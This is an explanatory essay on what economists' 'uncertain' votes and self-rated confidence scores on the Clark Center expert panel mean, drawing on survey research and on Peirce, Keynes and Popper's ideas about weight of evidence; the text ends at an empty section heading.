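# Self-rated confidence when experts answer "uncertain"

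## How expert panels collect answers and confidence ratings

Some surveys ask experts whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are in their answer. Probably the best-known one in economics comes from the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, which sends policy statements to a panel of prominent economists. Each member picks an answer on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "uncertain" in the middle, and rates their confidence from 1 to 10. The rating is fairly easy to interpret when the answer is "agree", but it is often hard to tell what it refers to when the answer is "uncertain".

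Around November 2024, the panel voted on whether closing the US Department of Education would have "no measurable effect" on the average schoolchild, given that much of the department's budget goes to colleges and their students. Richard Thaler, the Chicago behavioral economist who won the 2017 Nobel prize, answered "uncertain" and rated his confidence 10, the top of the scale. His comment, on his Clark Center voting record, explains the rating: "I am sure that this is not a good question." He then asked whether the department's other work is worth its cost and answered, "Dunno!" The median vote was "disagree" and the median confidence was 5.

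Judging by Thaler's comment, his 10 meant he was sure that the question was bad. He said he had no idea on the substance. Without the comment, most people would probably guess that he knew the evidence well and thought it evenly balanced.

Another panelist had much the same complaint but gave the opposite rating. The Clark Center's *Michael Greenstone* page lists the Chicago energy economist's answer to the same statement as "uncertain" with confidence 1. Greenstone wrote that he didn't know how to answer because it was unclear from the statement what would happen to the department's money. Thaler's 10 was about the wording, but a 10 can also be about the state of the evidence. The Stanford education economist Caroline Hoxby answered "uncertain" with confidence 10 on whether New York's proposed tolls would push a lot of traffic into the areas around central Manhattan. Her reason, on the Clark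 Center's *Caroline Hoxby* page, was that nobody has good estimates of how traffic shifts between those areas, so anyone who claims to know "is just guessing".

Thaler didn't always handle a bad question the same way, either. In the next poll, he objected to a statement on trade wars and global growth, saying he didn't know what he was supposed to assume. He chose "no opinion", and the Clark Center shows no confidence rating for him.

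### The panel and its members

Chicago Booth created the US Economic Experts Panel in 2011 through its Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), which later became the Clark Center. The Clark Center's archive of polls begins that year, but Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, who was a director of the initiative, put the start in late 2010 in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (2013). A European panel followed in December 2016, with 50 economists from 27 universities and business schools. The Clark Center's *Finance Panel* has more than 40 finance professors. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page, the center regularly polls over 80 economists in the US and Europe, and in the fall of 2026 the American economists were voting on Social Security's finances and on a proposed charge to universities whose foreign students stay to work in the US after graduating.

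An early account by the panel's organizers, reproduced on the law-business blog Adam Smith, Esq., describes the members as distinguished experts with "a keen interest in public policy", from different parts of the country, older and younger, and including Democrats, Republicans and independents. The organizers also argued that about 40 opinions are enough to reflect a larger population if the sample is representative of it. That condition matters because they picked the members by hand from a few elite universities. In *Male and female voices in economics* (2022), Hans Sievertsen and Sarah Smith found that the 53 Americans who had served on the panel worked at nine institutions, and 76 percent of them had earned their doctorates at one of just four. A percentage from the panel is best read as a fact about these particular economists, since the poll can't show whether it also holds for the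 profession at large.

The center emails each statement to the members individually, and they may consult any source before answering. Since they have time to look up the literature, a rating of 3 doesn't necessarily mean that an expert couldn't recall it. The expert may have chosen not to check. Members also know that the center will publish each vote, rating and comment under their names. Sievertsen and Smith (2024) point out in *Do Female Experts Face an Authority Gap?* that people may go back over those votes if a panelist is ever up for public office, which is a reason to take the answers seriously.

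Publicity may also have a less welcome effect. Sapienza and Zingales suspect that economists treat the statements a bit like exam questions, reading them very literally and giving the answer that fits the published literature. They offer this only as a hypothesis, but one of their comparisons fits it. On the panel, 92 percent agreed that the 2009 stimulus act had left unemployment lower at the end of 2010 than it would otherwise have been, while only 53 percent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among ordinary Americans, the figures were 46 and 43 percent.

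A single word in a statement can decide both an expert's answer and the confidence rating. Since September 2022 the Clark Center's *Methodology* has limited the statements to two words for the size of an effect. A "substantial" effect is large enough to matter for the behavior in question. A "measurable" effect has a clear direction, though experts might differ over whether it is substantial. Thaler agreed that the Manhattan tolls would substantially reduce congestion in the area they cover, but he rated his confidence 1, and his whole comment was that he wasn't sure about the word "substantial". Someone who saw only the 1 could easily have concluded that he doubted whether tolls reduce traffic.

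### The options, the rating and the two charts

Panelists answer on a five-point scale: "strongly disagree", "disagree", "uncertain", "agree" and "strongly agree". They can also choose "no opinion", which is not on the scale, or not answer. In the 2022 study, which covers 396 questions, an average of 82.5 percent of panelists gave some opinion on a question. The share of "uncertain" answers averaged about 22 percent and ranged from zero on some questions to 71 percent on one.

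Panelists and researchers do not always distinguish "uncertain" from "no opinion". When the panel was new, the blogger at Adam Smith, Esq. explained that "uncertain" means the panelist knows quite a bit about the subject and finds the evidence ambiguous, while "no opinion" means the panelist doesn't feel qualified. Some panelists do use "no opinion" this way. Hoxby chose it on a statement about foreign bribery law and wrote that "those who would just be pontificating should refrain". Thaler chose it on Argentina's currency, which he called way above his pay grade. But Thaler's and Greenstone's votes on the Department of Education don't fit this distinction. Sapienza and Zingales combine the two answers into one measure of uncertainty among economists, and Sievertsen and Smith count "uncertain", "no opinion" and not answering alike as the absence of a certain answer.

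The confidence rating is also ambiguous. The Clark Center describes the rating that accompanies each answer as the panelist's level of confidence "in the topic." Sievertsen and Smith say that panelists rate their confidence in their answer, and they interpret the number as the precision with which people hold their views. The two descriptions usually amount to much the same thing for an "agree" vote, but they can differ completely for an "uncertain" vote. An economist who knows little about school finance has low confidence in the topic, but may be entirely confident that "uncertain" is the right answer for her. The first description would lead her to give a low rating, such as 2, and the second a high one, such as 9.

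Most panelists seem to report low confidence when they answer "uncertain." In Sievertsen and Smith's data, confidence averages 4.6 on those answers and 8.0 on strong ones, so Thaler's 10 is far from typical. It was also unusual for him. His other ratings in the polls from about a year before to a few months after were all 1, 3 or 5, except for one 7.

The center publishes two charts for each poll. The unweighted chart gives the percentage of all panel members who chose each answer, counting those who didn't respond in the denominator. The Clark Center page for the Department of Education poll lists 45 economists, four of whom did not answer, so each vote counts for about 2.2 percent. The weighted chart leaves out those who did not answer and counts each response in proportion to its confidence rating, so Thaler's "uncertain" has ten times the weight of Greenstone's, even though they had the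 same basic objection to the statement.

### Some terms for judging a confidence rating

To find out whether a rating like this is any good, one needs a few ideas that come mostly from the study of forecasting.

The *probability of a claim* is how likely the expert thinks the claim is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecaster who gives 0.7 to "inflation will be above 3 percent next December" thinks it is a bit more than twice as likely to happen as not. The panel never asks for this number, so a panelist who answers "agree" with confidence 7 has not said that the statement has a 70 percent chance of being true.

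*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events to which she gives a probability of 0.7 will occur. *Discrimination* is how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. An expert's ratings discriminate if she tends to give 8 to answers that turn out right and 4 to answers that turn out wrong, but not if she gives 6 to every answer.

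A person can be well calibrated without being able to tell which answers are more likely to be right, and vice versa. In a city where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The panel's 1-to-10 scale has no agreed meaning in terms of probability, so it makes little sense to ask whether a 7 is well calibrated. We can still ask whether answers rated 7 turn out right more often than answers rated 3.

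The *Brier score* measures how accurate a probability forecast was. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

*Log-odds* express a probability *p* as the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). With natural logarithms, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.7 becomes about 0.85 and 0.3 becomes about −0.85, so the sign shows which way the expert leans and the size shows how strongly. The scale stretches the extremes, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 2.4, while the same increase in probability from 0.5 to 0.59 adds less than 0.4. This fits the intuition that near-certainty takes much more evidence than a mild leaning.

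A panel's combined answer depends on how it weights its experts. Suppose three experts give a claim probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. *Equal weighting* takes the plain average, about 0.73. *Confidence weighting* weights each answer by the expert's self-rated confidence. If the ratings are 2, 2 and 8, the third expert gets two-thirds of the weight and the group's answer rises to about 0.82. *Performance weighting* weights experts by how well they did on test questions whose answers the organizers already know. If the third expert did badly and gets only 10 percent of the weight, with the other two sharing the rest equally, the group's answer is 0.675.

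Experts outside the economics panel also rate their own confidence. In forecasting tournaments, entrants give probabilities for events such as elections, and organizers score them afterwards. The probability itself expresses the entrant's confidence. In structured expert elicitation, a family of methods common in risk analysis, specialists give a range for an unknown quantity, such as the chance that a dam fails, and in some versions they also say how sure they are that the true value lies inside it. In a Delphi study, a group answers anonymously, sees a summary of everyone's answers and then answers again, and organizers often have participants rate their own expertise or confidence. Surveys of AI researchers cover when machines will reach certain abilities or how likely various outcomes are, and some include a question about how certain the respondent is. The economics panel has also voted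 on AI's effects on growth and jobs, according to the Clark Center archive.

All of these, and Thaler's 10 in particular, raise three questions. Does the rating refer to the claim, the evidence, the expert's own competence or the question? Are experts right more often when they rate themselves higher? And does a group's answer get closer to the truth when its more confident members are given more weight, as in the second of the center's charts?

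## What experts mean when they answer "uncertain"

Thaler and Greenstone answered "uncertain" to the statement about closing the Department of Education, and both objected to it. Larry Samuelson, an economic theorist at Yale, also answered "uncertain" and rated his confidence 1, but he apparently had no trouble with the wording. In his comment, on the Clark Center's record of his votes, he gave a reason to agree, that most of the department's programs serve colleges, and a reason to disagree, that it can have a "significant effect" on schools through the federal laws it administers.

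### Reasons for the same vote

Samuelson often answers "uncertain" because he sees two effects working in opposite directions. Asked whether doubling tariffs on Chinese solar components would boost jobs in the American clean-technology sector, he wrote that some buyers would switch to domestic manufacturers but domestic prices would also rise, so the net effect was unclear. Asked whether matching other countries' trade barriers would substantially reduce the US trade deficit, he expected imports to fall at first but saw "too many moving parts" to be confident of the net result. He answered "uncertain" to both and rated his confidence 1 each time. This is fairly close to what people usually imagine behind an "uncertain" vote, an expert who knows the subject and finds it evenly balanced. But he may have been weighing theoretical effects of unknown size rather than good studies with evenly split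 results.

Experts sometimes answer "uncertain" because nobody has the evidence. Samuelson was uncertain whether sanctions were substantially limiting Russia's ability to wage war, because it is hard to know what would have happened without them. He was also uncertain whether market deployment is a better way to assess AI's potential harms than slowing research down, since "we have no experience assessing or controlling" harms of that kind. He rated his confidence in both answers at 1.

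Hoxby's 10 on New York's tolls had a similar basis, the lack of good estimates. Samuelson commented on the same statement that it is harder to predict how people will substitute away from driving into the toll zone. The two economists answered "uncertain" for much the same reason, but their ratings were at opposite ends of the scale. Hoxby seems to have rated how sure she was that the question can't yet be answered, while Samuelson seems to have rated how sure he was of any prediction about traffic.

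An expert may also answer "uncertain" because they don't know evidence that others do. This is probably common on a panel that votes on everything from bribery law to supermarket mergers, but panelists rarely mention it in their comments. Samuelson commented on nine of his eleven "uncertain" votes between about the start of 2024 and early 2025, and never said that he hadn't read the literature. People may be reluctant to write that under their own names, and may choose "no opinion" instead. James Stock, a Harvard econometrician and former member of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, may have done this on both statements about foreign bribery law, where he chose "no opinion" and left no comment.

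Stock explained his vote on a plan to stop insurers from canceling home policies for a year in parts of California hit by wildfires. The statement was that the plan would shrink the private insurance market in the longer term. According to the Clark Center's record, he answered "uncertain" with confidence 4 and wrote that it "depends on what it is paired with". He thought the plan would do further damage if the state also capped prices, but that damage was less likely if insurers could charge enough to cover the added risk. He had a reasonably clear view of each case, but the statement didn't specify which one to assume. We can't tell from the 4 how sure he was about either.

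Experts who object to a statement's wording can give nearly any confidence rating. Abhijit Banerjee, the MIT development economist who shared the 2019 Nobel prize, answered "uncertain" with confidence 5 on whether putting marijuana in a less restricted legal category would raise social welfare. His comment in the Clark Center's record begins "I am not sure what you mean by social welfare". He had a similar problem with a statement that the gains from tripling steel tariffs would outweigh the losses, and chose "no opinion" because he didn't know how to weigh widespread losses against gains for a small group of workers. Counting Thaler and Greenstone, objections to wording have led to "uncertain" with confidence 1, 5 and 10, and to "no opinion" with no rating.

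Finally, some experts may have a view and prefer not to commit to it. No panelist is likely to admit this in a comment, but the votes suggest that experts don't always draw the line between "uncertain" and a mild opinion in the same place. Samuelson voted "uncertain" on solar tariffs and jobs because of offsetting effects. He again mentioned an offsetting effect that was "difficult to predict" when asked about tariffs on Chinese steel and jobs in the steel industry, but he voted "agree" with confidence 6. He may have had good reason to treat the two industries differently.

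Panelists also differ from one another in this respect. Asked whether countries facing higher American tariffs would be better off retaliating with targeted tariffs, Samuelson answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 1, Banerjee "uncertain" with a 5 and Stock "disagree" with a 3. Stock might have been about as unsure as the other two but more willing to pick a side.

### "Uncertain" and "no opinion"

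The distinction the blogger at Adam Smith, Esq. drew in 2011 would sort some of these cases. Samuelson's moving parts would count as "uncertain", and an expert who hasn't read the literature would choose "no opinion". But the distinction is the blogger's own. The organizers' text, which the blog quotes at length, explains how they picked the members but doesn't define the voting options. The distinction also doesn't clearly cover Stock's missing condition or Banerjee's complaint about wording.

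Panelists used both options from the start. In an early poll on whether China was holding down its exchange rate, 10 percent chose "uncertain" and 7 percent chose "no opinion". On a panel of about 40, that is four economists and three. If one of the four read the options differently from the blogger and belonged in the other group, "no opinion" would be the more common answer. Researchers who pool the two answers avoid this problem, but they lose any distinction between experts who have studied a question and those who haven't.

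### The middle option as a hidden "don't know"

Survey researchers have studied the same difficulty in opinion polls, where the middle option is usually something like "neither agree nor disagree". Martinsson (2019), in a presentation on scale midpoints, lists reasons earlier studies have found for choosing it, including ambivalence, having no opinion, lack of interest and lack of knowledge. He points out that analysts normally treat the answers as an ordered scale with the middle option halfway along, which makes sense only if people who choose it hold an intermediate view.

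The Clark Center relies on that order when it reports a median vote. If 18 of 40 panelists agree with a statement, 10 are uncertain and 12 disagree, the median vote is "uncertain". But if 6 of the uncertain panelists had no view and had chosen "no opinion" instead, the median of the remaining 34 votes would be "agree".

Researchers can find out how often this happens by asking people why they chose the middle, as Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) did in *Middle alternatives revisited*. In April and May 2008, interviewers for the polling company Ipsos MORI asked each of 3,113 people in Britain one of three questions, chosen at random. The questions were about satisfaction with the European Commission, the importance of Britain being at the forefront of nanotechnology, and whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers. The interviewers then asked anyone who chose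 the middle option to pick "I don't really have an opinion on this issue", "I have an opinion which is right in the middle on this issue", or neither. Those who said neither explained their choice in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

| Question | Chose the middle option | Of these, said they had no opinion | Of these, said their opinion was in the middle | No opinion, after coders sorted the rest |
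|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 30% | 65% | 16% | 79% |
| Nanotechnology | 12% | 66% | 13% | 84% |
| Genetically modified food | 27% | 53% | 25% | 69% |

Most people who chose the middle answer had no opinion, and at most a quarter said they were truly neutral. Men appeared significantly more satisfied with the European Commission than women until the researchers moved these hidden "don't knows" out of the middle category. The difference then shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

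The wording of the follow-up matters a lot. According to Sturgis and colleagues, Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009) asked people in the middle whether they leaned one way or the other. Using those leanings didn't improve the measurements, so the researchers concluded that people who chose the middle belonged there. But their question could only identify people hiding a mild opinion, not those with no opinion.

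The economics panel offers "no opinion", but a similar option did little to reduce middle answers when the researchers tested it. In October 2008 they repeated two of the questions with a new sample and put "don't know" on the answer card for a random half. On the European Commission, 24 percent chose the middle with the option on the card and 25 percent without it. "Don't know" answers rose from 24 to 31 percent, but the extra ones came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. With the follow-up question, the researchers found about as many hidden "don't knows" as before. The option also had no real effect on how many people chose the middle for genetically modified food.

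The researchers think people choose the middle to save face, and they have some evidence. When asked about the European Commission, 46 percent of those who chose the middle and later admitted to having no opinion were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30 percent of those who openly said "don't know". The researchers found a similar pattern for genetically modified food, and a weaker one for nanotechnology that could be due to chance. If laziness were the main reason, one would expect the less interested people to choose the middle. It looks more as though people who feel they ought to have an opinion find it harder to say that they don't.

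### Fifty-fifty

Asking for a probability doesn't get rid of the problem. When surveys ask for the percent chance of an event, surprisingly many people answer 50. According to Gouret's *What can we learn from the fifties?* (2015), Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) argued that some of these people mean "fifty-fifty" in the sense of "I really don't know".

In 2008, the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans, asked people for the chance that mutual fund shares would gain value over the next year. It then asked those who answered 50 percent whether they thought a gain and a loss were about equally likely or were "unsure about the chances". Everyone except the unsure group got a second probability question. Hudomiet, Kézdi and Willis (2010) used the answers to study expectations around the stock market crash that October. Their analysis excluded people who were unsure,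 which is sensible if their 50s weren't really probabilities.

Gouret used another American survey, from 1999 to 2001, to estimate how many answers of 50 percent carried no information, without asking respondents directly. Respondents first gave the lowest and highest amounts that a $1,000 investment in a mutual fund might be worth in a year, then the chance that it would be worth more than each of several thresholds. Someone who gave a range of $600 to $1,100 would first get a threshold of $500. Since that is below the person's minimum, the chance of exceeding it should be close to 100 percent, and an answer of 50 makes no sense. Gouret could check many answers this way because the first threshold was at or below the respondent's minimum in 70 percent of cases. He concluded that at least 65 percent of the 50s carried no information.

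He also found that at least 30 percent of the uninformative answers were numbers other than 50, mostly multiples of 5 or 10. The equivalent on the economics panel would be an economist who knows little about a topic and answers "agree" with a confidence of 5.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether each number was a good estimate or they didn't know. People were more likely to say they didn't know after answering 50% than after giving other numbers. Estimates from people who said they didn't know were less strongly related to age, disease and visits to specialists, all of which should affect survival, so these people seem to have been honest about not knowing.

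Another approach is to let people say how vague their probability is. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, asked participants in the Health and Retirement Study about their chances of developing dementia late in life, and allowed them to answer with a range. Nearly half did not have a precise probability in mind. Answers of "20 to 80 percent" and exactly 50 percent have the same midpoint, but the range shows that the person knows very little.

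### Uncertainty about one's own reasoning

People can also give a middle answer because the problem is hard to think through, even when they have all the information they need. Enke and Graeber (2023) studied this in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, using experiments with more than 3,000 online participants. *Cognitive uncertainty* is, roughly, a person's doubt about whether their answer is the best one given what they know.

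In one of their tasks, there are two bags of 100 balls. Suppose bag A has 75 red balls and 25 blue ones, and bag B has the reverse. A computer picks a bag, with odds the participant knows, and draws one or more balls from it. The participant sees the balls and states the probability that they came from bag A. If the two bags were equally likely and the computer draws one red ball, the right answer is 75 percent. Suppose the participant says 70. She then states how certain she is that the best possible guess lies between 69 and 71 percent. If she is 60 percent certain, her cognitive uncertainty is 40 percent.

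Enke and Graeber model the average answer like this:

answer = λ × (correct answer) + (1 − λ) × d

Here *d* is the default, the answer a person would give without thinking about the problem, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the person's thinking gets noisier. In the experiments on beliefs, estimates of *d* were very close to 0.5. If *d* is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the average answer is 0.74 when the correct probability is 0.9, and 0.26 when it is 0.1. People who are unsure of their reasoning will therefore seem too pessimistic about likely events and too optimistic about unlikely ones, although they have no bias in either direction.

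The data fit this fairly well. When the correct probability rose by one point, answers rose by about 0.71 points among participants with no cognitive uncertainty and about 0.5 points among those with cognitive uncertainty of 50 percent. In a further experiment, the researchers made the task harder by presenting some of the numbers as small math problems. This raised cognitive uncertainty by 48 percent and pushed answers closer to the middle, which suggests that difficulty itself causes the pull. They saw the same tendency when they asked about the stock market.

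A pull towards the middle isn't enough to explain why some people answer exactly 0.5, however. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), participants who received an irrelevant clue often changed their probability to exactly 0.5, even when they had started far from it. The paper notes that cognitive uncertainty alone would predict only a partial move towards 0.5, such as from 0.8 to 0.65. It doesn't measure cognitive uncertainty, so it can't show how much this contributes. People who jump straight to 0.5 may have decided that they can't tell, and so call the two possibilities equally likely.

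Cognitive uncertainty is different from lacking evidence. The researchers' stock market question is about the best guess "given the information you have", so a person who knows almost nothing about stocks can still be sure that 50 percent is the right answer. Hoxby's 10 looks a bit like this. Samuelson's "too many moving parts" sounds more like the trouble that participants had with the harder bag problems. If so, the evidence might favor one side, and he answered "uncertain" because he couldn't add up the effects. But he might equally have added them up and found that they roughly cancel.

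### From the public to experts

Almost none of this research is about experts, and some of it probably applies to them better than the rest. The percentages from Britain almost certainly don't apply. Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose topics that few people think about, so that they would find enough people without opinions, and they describe their three questions as limiting cases. Economists voting on tariffs have usually thought about tariffs, and they have time to look things up. Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that people with little education or skill with numbers gave 50 percent as an answer more often than others because they didn't know the chances, and the panel obviously has few such people.

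Some direct evidence also suggests that experts use "uncertain" more selectively than the public does. Researchers writing for the Economics Observatory put ten of the panel's statements to 100 members of the American public. On average, 61 percent of the experts and 46 percent of the public agreed or disagreed. The rest chose "uncertain" or "no opinion" or, in the case of some experts, did not answer. The public's share varied little by topic, from 40 to 54 percent. The experts' share ranged from 46 percent on whether AI will substantially raise income growth to 76 percent on whether a secure supply of semiconductors should be a key goal of national policy. Some of that spread must be luck, since there were only 41 experts. Still, it is much more likely if economists hold back because the evidence is poor or the statement is vague than if they hold back mainly out of habit.

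The wish to save face could well be stronger among experts. In Britain, the more interested people hid their ignorance by choosing the middle answer, though they were only talking to an interviewer. The panelists are famous economists, and the center publishes their names. The word "uncertain" also makes hiding easier. Sturgis and colleagues attribute part of their result to the label "neither agree nor disagree", which is literally true of someone who has no opinion, and "uncertain" is at least as true of that person.

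The pull towards the middle is harder to judge. Enke and Graeber's participants came from websites where people do small paid tasks, and a trained economist would find the bag problem much easier than they did. But the panel's statements are much harder than the bag problem. It is difficult for anyone to work out what a tariff does to employment after prices, exchange rates and other governments have reacted, and the experiments suggest that the pull depends on difficulty.

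The panel has no follow-up question like the one in Britain, and the comment box only partly makes up for this because members can leave it empty. Samuelson usually explains his answers there. Over the same run of polls, from about the start of 2024 to early 2025, Banerjee answered "uncertain" 19 times, always rating his confidence 4, 5 or 6, but he explained only his marijuana vote. Readers can't tell in which of the other 18 cases he had studied the evidence and found it balanced.

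## Confidence in a claim and confidence in "uncertain"

We could learn more from Banerjee's 4s, 5s and 6s if everyone agreed on what the rating measures. The people who publish and study the panel's votes describe it in at least four ways. As mentioned earlier, the Clark Center describes it as confidence "in the topic", and Sievertsen and Smith see it as precision. In *Are economists overconfident?*, the sociologists Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023) write that panelists rate their confidence in their view, and they use the number to measure how certain each panelist feels. The economists Sarsons and Xu described it on a London School of Economics blog as confidence in the accuracy of the answer. Someone who had read none of these might well assume that the number shows how strongly the expert feels, so that "agree" with a 10 is the strongest agreement possible.

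### What a 9 would mean

One statement put to the panel was that a federal minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find a job. Suppose one economist answers "agree" and another answers "uncertain", and both rate their confidence 9.

| If the rating measures | "Agree" with a 9 | "Uncertain" with a 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the topic | She knows the research well and thinks it supports the statement | She knows the research well and thinks it doesn't settle the matter |
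| Confidence in her view | She holds the view firmly | She firmly believes that the question is open |
| Belief that the answer is accurate | She thinks the statement is very likely true | She thinks "uncertain" is very likely the correct answer |
| Precision | She has a narrow range of job losses in mind, all of them noticeable | She has a narrow range in mind, right at the edge of what counts as noticeable |
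| Strength of opinion | She agrees strongly | A contradiction |

An economist who fits one of the entries for "agree" will usually fit most of the others, but the entries for "uncertain" describe quite different people.

If the rating is about accuracy, it is hard to say what would make "uncertain" accurate. If the minimum wage went up and employers stopped hiring low-skilled workers, "agree" would turn out to be right, but no change in employment could show that "uncertain" was right. That would have to depend on the evidence at the time, for instance on whether a sensible economist who had read everything would have declined to take a side. Sarsons and Xu didn't need to settle this, because they were comparing the average confidence of male and female panelists. But they also used the votes as a second measure of confidence, on which someone who often answers "uncertain" is less confident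 than someone who often agrees or disagrees strongly. Hoxby's vote on New York's tolls would make her look unsure on that measure and as sure as possible on her self-rating.

On the precision reading, high ratings beside "uncertain" should be rare. Suppose an economist would call a loss of 2 percent of low-skilled jobs or more "noticeable". If she thinks the loss would be somewhere between 0 and 8 percent, "uncertain" with a 2 makes sense. To answer "uncertain" with a 9, she would have to put the loss between about 1.9 and 2.1 percent, since a narrow range anywhere else would lead her to agree or disagree. High ratings do seem to be rare, given the average of 4.6, but most of the other readings could also explain that average. Sievertsen and Smith note that panelists can be uncertain but confident.

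Kozlowski and Van Gunten compare the ratings with a benchmark they call "reflexive confidence". Experts who meet it are more confident when their discipline agrees on an answer and when the topic is in their own field, and less confident when the discipline is divided. This standard seems sensible for someone who agrees with a statement, but an economist who votes "uncertain" because the profession is divided has already accounted for that division in her vote. If she then rates her confidence at 9 because she is quite sure that the profession is divided, she will look overconfident judged by her rating alone. Kozlowski and Van Gunten partly address this by also studying the choice of "uncertain" as a separate outcome.

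Strength of opinion is the easiest of the five to rule out as a general account. Panelists already express it in their votes by choosing "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Kozlowski and Van Gunten merged those answers with plain "agree" and "disagree" to avoid treating extreme answers as confident ones, and Sievertsen and Smith point out that panelists sometimes agree strongly without being confident. If the confidence rating measured strength of opinion, every "uncertain" vote should come with a 1. Samuelson did give 1s with his "uncertain" votes, but Banerjee gave 4s, 5s and 6s.

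Reading the rating as confidence in the topic is probably most useful for outsiders, since it would tell them who answered "uncertain" after judging the research and who did so because they hadn't read it. But even this reading doesn't cover Thaler's 10, because he was sure about the question itself.

### Probability and weight of evidence

The readings about topic and precision roughly concern how much evidence an expert has, while those about accuracy and strength are closer to which way the evidence points and how strongly. Philosophers have distinguished the two for about 150 years.

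In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined a large bag of beans with one bean taken out and hidden under a thimble. You have to judge the hidden bean's color by drawing other beans from the bag, one at a time, and putting each one back. If you draw one white bean and one black, you might say there is an even chance that the hidden bean is white, and you would say the same if you drew a thousand and about half were white. But only after the thousand draws could you bet on white over and over at even odds and be fairly sure of roughly breaking even. Peirce concluded that it takes two numbers to describe what you should believe, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. He thought the second number can matter more than the first when the knowledge is very slight, and that if you know nothing at all, the chance is indefinite rather than even.

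Peirce also proposed measuring belief by what amounts to the log-odds, because independent arguments then add up. The strength of your belief should be the total weight of the arguments in favor minus the total weight of the arguments against. An economist who knows twenty equally good arguments on each side of a question ends up at zero, and so does one who has never heard an argument about it.

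John Maynard Keynes named the second quantity the weight of an argument in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Loosely speaking, the probability depends on the difference between the favorable and unfavorable evidence, and the weight depends on their sum. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

Keynes thought an argument could gain weight without becoming more likely to be right. Suppose a doctor is 90 percent sure of a diagnosis, and then a test result makes a different illness just as likely. She now has more evidence but is less sure. Her 90 percent was still reasonable given what she knew at the time. An expert may likewise answer "uncertain" after a lot of reading has undermined an earlier opinion.

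Keynes also thought that we can compare weights only in some cases, the clearest being when one person has all of another's evidence and more. This is a problem for reading the panel's 1-to-10 scale as a measure of weight. If one panelist has read six papers on tariffs and another has read six on school vouchers, there is no obvious common unit in which both could be at 7.

The word "uncertain" has been used in both ways. According to the abstract of *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), Keynes wrote in his *General Theory* that it would be foolish to attach great weight to very uncertain matters, and explained in a footnote that "very uncertain" did not mean "very improbable". He referred readers to his earlier chapter on weight. So an economist who answers "uncertain" may mean, as Keynes did, that there isn't much to go on, or may only mean, in the everyday sense,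 that the claim could go either way.

### Two coins

In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that treating probability as a degree of belief leads to a paradox, which he called the "paradox of ideal evidence" (Stigler 2024, *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*). If you have never seen a particular penny tossed, you have no reason to favor either side, so the probability of heads on some later toss is one half. Suppose you then read a report on a million tosses of this penny, and almost exactly half were heads. The probability of heads is still one half. Popper reasoned that the report must therefore be irrelevant to the question, and that the degree of belief based on a million tosses must be the same as the degree of belief based on none.

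Statisticians often use a *beta distribution*, written Beta(*a*, *b*), to describe what someone believes about a coin. You start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every long-run share of heads as equally plausible, and add 1 to *a* for every head you see and 1 to *b* for every tail. The probability of heads on the next toss is *a*/(*a* + *b*). For an untested coin, still at Beta(1, 1), this is 1/2. For a coin that has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, at Beta(501, 501), it is 501/1,002, which is also 1/2.

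Then each coin is tossed once and comes up heads. The untested coin's distribution becomes Beta(2, 1), and its probability of heads rises to about 0.667. The tested coin's distribution becomes Beta(502, 501), and its probability rises to about 0.5005. The coins already differed before the toss in the range of plausible values for their long-run share of heads. The 95 percent interval ran from about 0.47 to 0.53 for the tested coin and from 0.025 to 0.975 for the untested one.

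The statistician Jimmie Savage, a leading defender of the view Popper was attacking, made nearly the same point in a letter to him that March. He saw no paradox. He would give heads a probability of one half in both cases, but he would give different odds on two heads in a row. The chance is 1/4 for a coin that had been tossed a million times, as in Popper's example, but he would put it higher for a coin he knew nothing about, because a first head would be some evidence that the coin favors heads. With the beta distributions above, the chance of two heads is 1/3 for the untested coin and just over 1/4 for the tested one.

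Stigler thinks Popper misunderstood the mathematics of the people he was criticizing. Someone who reasons as Savage did has a distribution of beliefs about the coin, and Popper looked only at its average. The million tosses do not change the average, but they concentrate the distribution tightly around it. Popper did not address this point in his reply to the letter, and he reprinted his paradox in 1959 essentially unchanged.

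Popper was wrong about the coin, but his mistake is natural for survey readers. A poll that collects one number from each expert keeps only the average, so its readers really are in the position Popper thought everyone was in.

The philosopher James M. Joyce extended the idea beyond coins in a 2005 paper, *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence*. He separated the balance of the evidence, which is how decisively it favors one side, from its weight. The probability itself reflects the balance, while the weight usually affects how far new evidence could move that probability. He also described specificity, which is how well the evidence distinguishes one possibility from another. He thought that no single probability properly represents unspecific evidence.

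Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, notes that weight has no generally accepted measure, and defends measuring it by the imprecision of a probability, an approach he takes from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. In the simplest version, someone might put the untested coin's chance of heads anywhere between 0 and 1, and the tested coin's between 0.47 and 0.53. Popper's million tosses would then make a difference by narrowing the range.

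### When one probability is enough

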